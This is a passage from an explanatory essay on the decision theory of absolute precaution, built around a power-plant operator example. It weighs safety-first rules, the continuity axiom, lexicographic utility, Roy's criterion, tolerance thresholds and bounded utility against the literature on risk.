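2. The operator faces the same choice many times over a long horizon.
3. Nobody can estimate the probability or the size of the loss well enough to price it.
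4. A workable safe option exists.

The conclusion is that the operator should never take an action that might lead to failure, whatever it would earn.

### Testing the premises

Irreversibility makes a loss larger, but not infinite. When the plant fails, an operator who would otherwise have held loses output with a discounted value of about 100, and expected value already includes that loss. Stefánsson's *A trilemma for the lexical utility model of the precautionary principle* discusses a stronger notion, the "terminal" catastrophe, after which nothing makes any difference. Human extinction may be the clearest example. Losing one plant is not terminal, since its owner can build another. A better defence of the first premise is that survival leaves room for correction. An operator who holds for a year can start reaching when better data arrive, but one who has lost the plant cannot go back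 to holding. That is a good reason to wait, though it weakens once there is little left to learn.

Repeating a 1 in 10,000 risk enough times makes failure nearly certain, but the gains also add up. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz (2005), in *Value and Unacceptable Risk*, point out that someone who keeps refusing microscopic risks may forgo a very large total gain, even though the combined risk might still have been very small. In the three-state example, an operator gains about 200 units by reaching 100 times and then holding, with a failure probability of just under 1 per cent. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz defend the cautious person by replying that a refusal can be reasonable as a single decision even if it would be unreasonable as a general policy. This doesn't help the kernel, which is a general policy. Its defender can instead argue that the operator has the same reason to reach tomorrow as today,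 so only a flat rule will stop the reaching. This argument is convincing if nobody counts the reaches, but a shield that counts them makes it much less so.

As for the third premise, a decision doesn't always need good estimates. Suppose the operator knows only that a "reach" causes failure between once in 1,000 times and once in a million. The break-even penalty is then between about 1,900 and 2 million. If the operator also knows that the loss is below that range, or knows that it is above it, expected value still gives a clear answer.

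Within the range it does not, and Stefánsson quotes a pragmatic defence of strict precaution for such cases. When the probabilities and utilities are too indeterminate for standard decision theory and someone has to act, a rule that puts safety first at least offers a simple rationale. Stefánsson doubts that values have this structure, but accepts that the rule may often work better in practice. But ignorance can affect the safe option too. "Hold" is viable only because the model contains no route from it to failure. The third premise therefore supports exclusion only if the operator knows the safe option much better than the risky one, for instance because engineers understand why a plant at normal load cannot overheat.

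Sometimes no safe option exists. In *How to Model Lexical Priority*, Smith describes a doctor whose patient will die without treatment. Three drugs would each cure the disease, but each may cause a fatal reaction, with a probability of 20 per cent for the first, 1 per cent for the second and almost zero for the third. The third is obviously the right choice, but a rule that only excludes risky actions rejects all three.

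Holding gives up 2 units per step, so an owner who calls it "workable" has already weighed that loss against the danger. The owner would probably reconsider if normal load earned almost nothing. Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration, a well-known statement of the precautionary principle, has a similar qualification. It bars states from using a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone "cost-effective measures" against serious or irreversible damage. A defender of the kernel can accept this and answer that it is better to weigh the loss once, while designing the system, than at every step under pressure to produce more.

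The premises justify a large penalty for failure, set with a generous margin for error. Forbidding any action that risks failure goes further, because the ban applies however large the benefit and however small the risk.

### The continuity axiom

In *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior*, von Neumann and Morgenstern derive the expected utility rule from a few axioms about preferences. One of them, continuity, applies to any three outcomes where X is better than Y and Y is better than Z. It requires that some lottery between X and Z be better than Y, and that another be worse. However bad Z is, a small enough chance of it must therefore be worth taking to get X instead of Y.

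Let X be an output of 3 units, Y an output of 1 unit, and Z the loss of the plant, at a cost of a million units. A lottery gives Z with probability q and X otherwise. An operator who maximises expected return prefers the lottery to a certain Y if

3(1 − q) − 1,000,000q > 1,

which is true when q is below about 1 in 500,000. An operator who never risks failure prefers Y at that probability, at one in a trillion, and at every other positive value of q. No lottery between X and Z is then better than Y, so these preferences violate continuity.

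It is disputed whether refusing a tiny risk of death for a small gain is irrational. People cross busy streets to hunt for a bargain, which suggests that they do accept such risks. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz answer that this behaviour does not settle whether someone who refuses them is being unreasonable.

They also give a more troubling argument, which repairs an earlier one by the philosopher Larry Temkin. Take five incomes, a to e, each slightly lower than the one before, and suppose that a person is willing to gamble between neighbours:

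- b is as good as an even chance of a or c;
- c is as good as an even chance of b or d;
- d is as good as an even chance of c or e.

If we replace d in the second line with the gamble in the third, and then replace c in the first line with the result, the person must regard b as exactly as good as a lottery with a 1/2 chance of a, 1/4 of b, 1/8 of c and 1/8 of e. A longer chain can descend a dollar at a time from more than $1 million a year to nothing. Someone who accepts every small gamble in that chain must then accept some risk of ruin for the chance of one more dollar.

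Anyone who refuses that risk has to reject substituting equally good prizes, give up transitivity, or find a step in the chain at which to stop gambling. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz suspect that the mistake is being willing to gamble at every small step. The three-state example has an obvious stopping point because no partial failure lies between Exposed and Failed, but a failure set defined by a number of casualties has no obvious stopping point.

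### Lexicographic utility

Preferences that always put safety first are lexicographic. They rank options by safety and consider other goals only to break ties. Nakamura credits Hausner (1954) with first extending expected utility theory to such preferences. *A Study of Lexicographic Expected Utility* gives a simpler derivation of the central result, that a list of utilities in order of priority can represent these preferences. Blume et al., in *Lexicographic choice under uncertainty*, also assign each gamble a list of expected utilities and compare the lists lexicographically.

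In the version that Stefánsson examines, the list has two entries:

EU₁ = −P(failure)

EU₂ = expected utility from ordinary costs and benefits

The decision-maker picks the option with the higher EU₁ and uses EU₂ only to break ties. If the operator starts at Home and EU₂ includes no penalty for failure, three of the possible policies compare as follows.

| Policy | EU₁ | EU₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Always hold | 0 | 100 |
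| Reach once, then hold | −0.0001 | 102 |
| Always reach | −1 | 297 |

The policy of always holding ranks first, and would still rank first if "reach" earned a billion units. From any state in the kernel, this rule selects the same policies as maximising reward using only viable actions.

The lexicographic rule has an advantage over an infinite penalty when every option is risky. Smith explains that an infinite penalty gives all three of the doctor's drugs an expected utility of minus infinity, so the theory permits any of them. The lexicographic rule selects the drug with the lowest risk.

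Although the rule gives safety absolute priority, it leads to no caution at all in the leaky plant. Every policy there eventually fails, so EU₁ is −1 for all of them, and the tie-breaker selects always reaching. A finite horizon breaks the tie, but then even the smallest difference in failure probability overrides any amount of output.

### Roy's safety-first criterion

Finance has an older rule that also begins with the probability of disaster. *Roy's Safety‐First Portfolio Principle in Financial Risk Management of Disastrous Events* (Chiu, Wong and Li, 2012) describes A. D. Roy's criterion as choosing the portfolio with the lowest probability of disaster while staying within the budget and keeping expected final wealth no lower than the disaster level.

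An investor who knows only the mean m and the standard deviation σ of final wealth can still apply the idea. By Chebyshev's inequality, the probability of ending at or below a disaster level d is at most

σ² / (m − d)², if m is above d.

With d = 100, a portfolio with a mean of 110 and a standard deviation of 4 has a bound of 0.16. One with a mean of 130 and a standard deviation of 15 has a bound of 0.25, so the investor chooses the first despite its lower mean.

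The constraint on the mean prevents a perverse result. Suppose an investor has 90, and disaster means ending below 100. Keeping the money makes disaster certain, but a bet that pays 100 with probability 0.8 and nothing otherwise lowers the probability to 0.2. An investor who only minimised the probability of disaster would take the bet, at the risk of losing everything. The constraint excludes the bet, which has a mean of 80, but it also excludes keeping the 90, so this investor needs another option.

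Minimising the probability of disaster is the same as maximising an expected utility that is 1 without disaster and 0 with it, so on its own it satisfies continuity. *Safety First* (Levy and Sarnat, 1972) calls this rule "an expected utility principle". An investor violates continuity by also preferring more wealth to less but never accepting any extra risk of disaster to get it.

The effect of any rule about probabilities depends heavily on which event it concerns. *Risk and Uncertainty* describes as only superficially attractive an axiom under which people should choose whichever option is more likely to leave them better off. In the three-state example, reaching once and then holding has a 9,999 in 10,000 chance of leaving the operator better off than always holding would. Under the axiom, the operator should therefore reach once, even if failure would destroy a city.

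### The objection from tiny probabilities

If safety has absolute priority, tiny risks can forbid ordinary activities. In Smith's example, a short drive to a pharmacy to buy painkillers for a friend with a headache has perhaps a 1 in 10 million chance of killing someone. Under either an infinite penalty or a lexicographic rule, the friend has to put up with the headache, and so would any number of other people. Huemer's *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk* (2010) raises the same problem for moral rules. Almost any action has some chance of breaking a forgotten promise, so an absolute ban on risking a broken promise would forbid almost everything.

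Giving absolute priority to avoiding extinction can also let speculative dangers decide important questions. Before the Large Hadron Collider's first test run in 2008, critics feared it might create a black hole and end humanity. CERN's safety review found no danger, because nature had already produced such collisions many times. Stefánsson thinks the experiment was justifiable, but also that nobody could have been completely certain it was safe. Under an absolute priority, the slightest doubt would have been enough to stop it.

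A defender of the kernel can reply that its strictness applies only to transitions in the model, and that a sensible modeller would leave out the black hole. Stefánsson reports that supporters of lexicographic utility similarly note that practical models often omit unlikely events. This reply concedes a lot, because the modeller first uses judgement to treat some small probabilities as zero, and the absolute prohibition covers only what is left.

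Weighing also runs into problems when probabilities are tiny. In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, Beckstead and Thomas (2023) imagine a dying person who is certain of one more year of life. A devil offers to multiply the number of years by ten if the person accepts a 0.1 per cent lower chance of getting them. Each such trade looks good, but after 50,000 of them the person has less than one chance in 10²¹ of living for 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years, and will almost certainly die that night.

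"A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values" proves that every theory of risky choice has at least one of three unwelcome features. It may be reckless and recommend giving up any sure thing for a tiny chance of a large enough gain. It may be timid and permit refusing an arbitrarily large gain to avoid a slight fall in its probability. Or its rankings may be intransitive. The same is true of losses. If losses have no upper limit, an operator who maximises expected value would sacrifice any fixed amount of output to avoid a one in 10²¹ chance of a large enough loss. An operator who strictly excludes failure would make the same sacrifice to avoid that chance of any failure, even a modest one.

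### A tolerance threshold

One reply is to ignore any risk below a threshold, which permits the drive to the pharmacy but creates an arbitrary jump at the threshold. Suppose that CERN had disregarded the black hole because its probability was just below the threshold, and that one more dissenting professor had then pushed the estimate just above it. The experiment's benefits would have justified it before the professor spoke, but no benefit could have justified it afterwards. The underlying difficulty, which Barrington (2022) describes in *Deontological decision theory*, is that if some benefit outweighs a small risk, it seems that a larger benefit should outweigh a larger risk.

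Making the threshold vague does not solve the problem. Each policy in a series might be slightly riskier and more profitable than the one before. If no small step crosses the threshold, each policy is better than its predecessor, but the last is so dangerous that it is worse than the first, so the preferences are cyclic. The alternative is to say that neither policy is permissible in borderline cases, which leaves the decision-maker with nothing to choose.

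A threshold also lets people split one risk into many, each small enough to pass if judged alone, as "reach" did with the shields that kept no count. Huemer considers applying the limit to whole sequences of actions instead. But even if courts convict only when the probability of innocence is below a thousandth of the limit, over millions of trials the probability of punishing at least one innocent person will almost certainly exceed the limit, so the rule would prohibit almost any criminal justice system. It is also unclear whose risks to add together. If jurors count only their own, the proof they require depends on which earlier trials they sat on.

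A company can divide one risk budget among its plants, but independent actors have nobody to divide a budget among them. Limiting the risk to each potential victim doesn't work either. In an example from Huemer, a soldier in a just war who follows a 10 per cent limit may not shoot one person who has a 10.1 per cent chance of being an innocent civilian. But the soldier may let a computer choose one of ten cities at random and destroy it, killing a million civilians, because each of them faced a risk of only 10 per cent.

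Thresholds that apply to each possible outcome separately have a further flaw, because the result depends on how finely the outcomes are divided. Smith describes a pile of 10 million pills, ten of them poisonous, and a threshold of 1 in 5 million. Poisoning has a probability of 1 in a million, so it counts if treated as one outcome, but it is ignored if each poisonous pill is a separate outcome. If each harmless pill is also a separate outcome, every outcome is ignored and there is no basis for a decision. Pruss (2022) makes the same point with a game that pays a random whole number of dollars from −1 to some very large N. The game is clearly worth playing, but every result is improbable enough to ignore. Epsilon-viability avoids this flaw because its tolerance applies to the total probability of entering the failure set by any route.

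Smith proposes ignoring abnormal outcomes, meaning those that would require special explanation, instead of improbable ones. Someone who spends an hour unprotected among infectious patients has only a small chance of catching the disease in any particular second, but an infection in that second would need no special explanation, so it still counts. Dividing an outcome does not make its parts more abnormal, so splitting a risk is no longer a way to ignore it. But the rule still has a sharp boundary, and Stefánsson argues that it produces the same kind of jump.

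### A narrower failure set

A designer can instead keep the prohibition absolute and apply it to fewer outcomes. If the failure set contains extinction but not traffic deaths, anyone may drive to the pharmacy as long as the drive cannot contribute to extinction.

Forbidding catastrophic risk works best where catastrophe differs in kind from outcomes just short of it. Stefánsson grants, at least for the sake of argument, that extinction differs in this way from near-extinction, and that the same may be true of a climatic tipping point or the collapse of an ecosystem. But many harms come in degrees. In another of Stefánsson's examples, a government is about to decide against a lockdown because its experts agree that the number of extra intensive-care patients will stay one below the level it has defined as catastrophic. Then an unreliable adviser predicts one more patient. Because there is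 a slight chance that the adviser is right, no economic gain can justify staying open under such a rule, even though one extra patient makes a trivial difference from society's point of view.

Narrowing the failure set does not answer the objection about speculative risks, because the collider still could not have run. Someone would also have to weigh all the harms outside the set, using estimates that are too unreliable according to the third premise. This division may still be right for the plant's owner, who could put a meltdown that poisons a region in the failure set and leave out a ruined turbine.

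### A bounded utility function

The third reply is to drop absolute priority and limit how bad any outcome can be. A small enough probability of the worst outcome then matters very little, so the drive is acceptable and continuity holds. However, the choice of limit alone can determine the conclusion, as it did for heavy-tailed losses.

If disutility has an upper bound, further harm adds very little to it near that bound. Suppose that the disutility of deaths approaches a maximum of 1, and that each additional million deaths halves the remaining distance to that maximum. Ten million deaths then have a disutility of about 0.9990, and twenty million about 0.999999. A decision-maker with this function would prefer a 99.9 per cent chance of twenty million deaths to the certainty of ten million. Beckstead and Thomas doubt that harms lose their importance in this way, since an additional year of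 suffering seems as bad as the one before. They also object to the corresponding limit on the value of good outcomes, because it could make rescuing hundreds of millions of people from extreme poverty almost worthless if many good things had happened long ago in distant galaxies.

Huemer recommends a simpler form of weighing. If an act that is certain to break a moral rule has a large but finite weight W, then an act with probability p of breaking it has weight p × W. This formula has no threshold, and splitting a small risk into parts barely changes the total. It requires estimates of both p and W, and if W can grow without limit as more people suffer, extremely improbable disasters can dominate the decision again.
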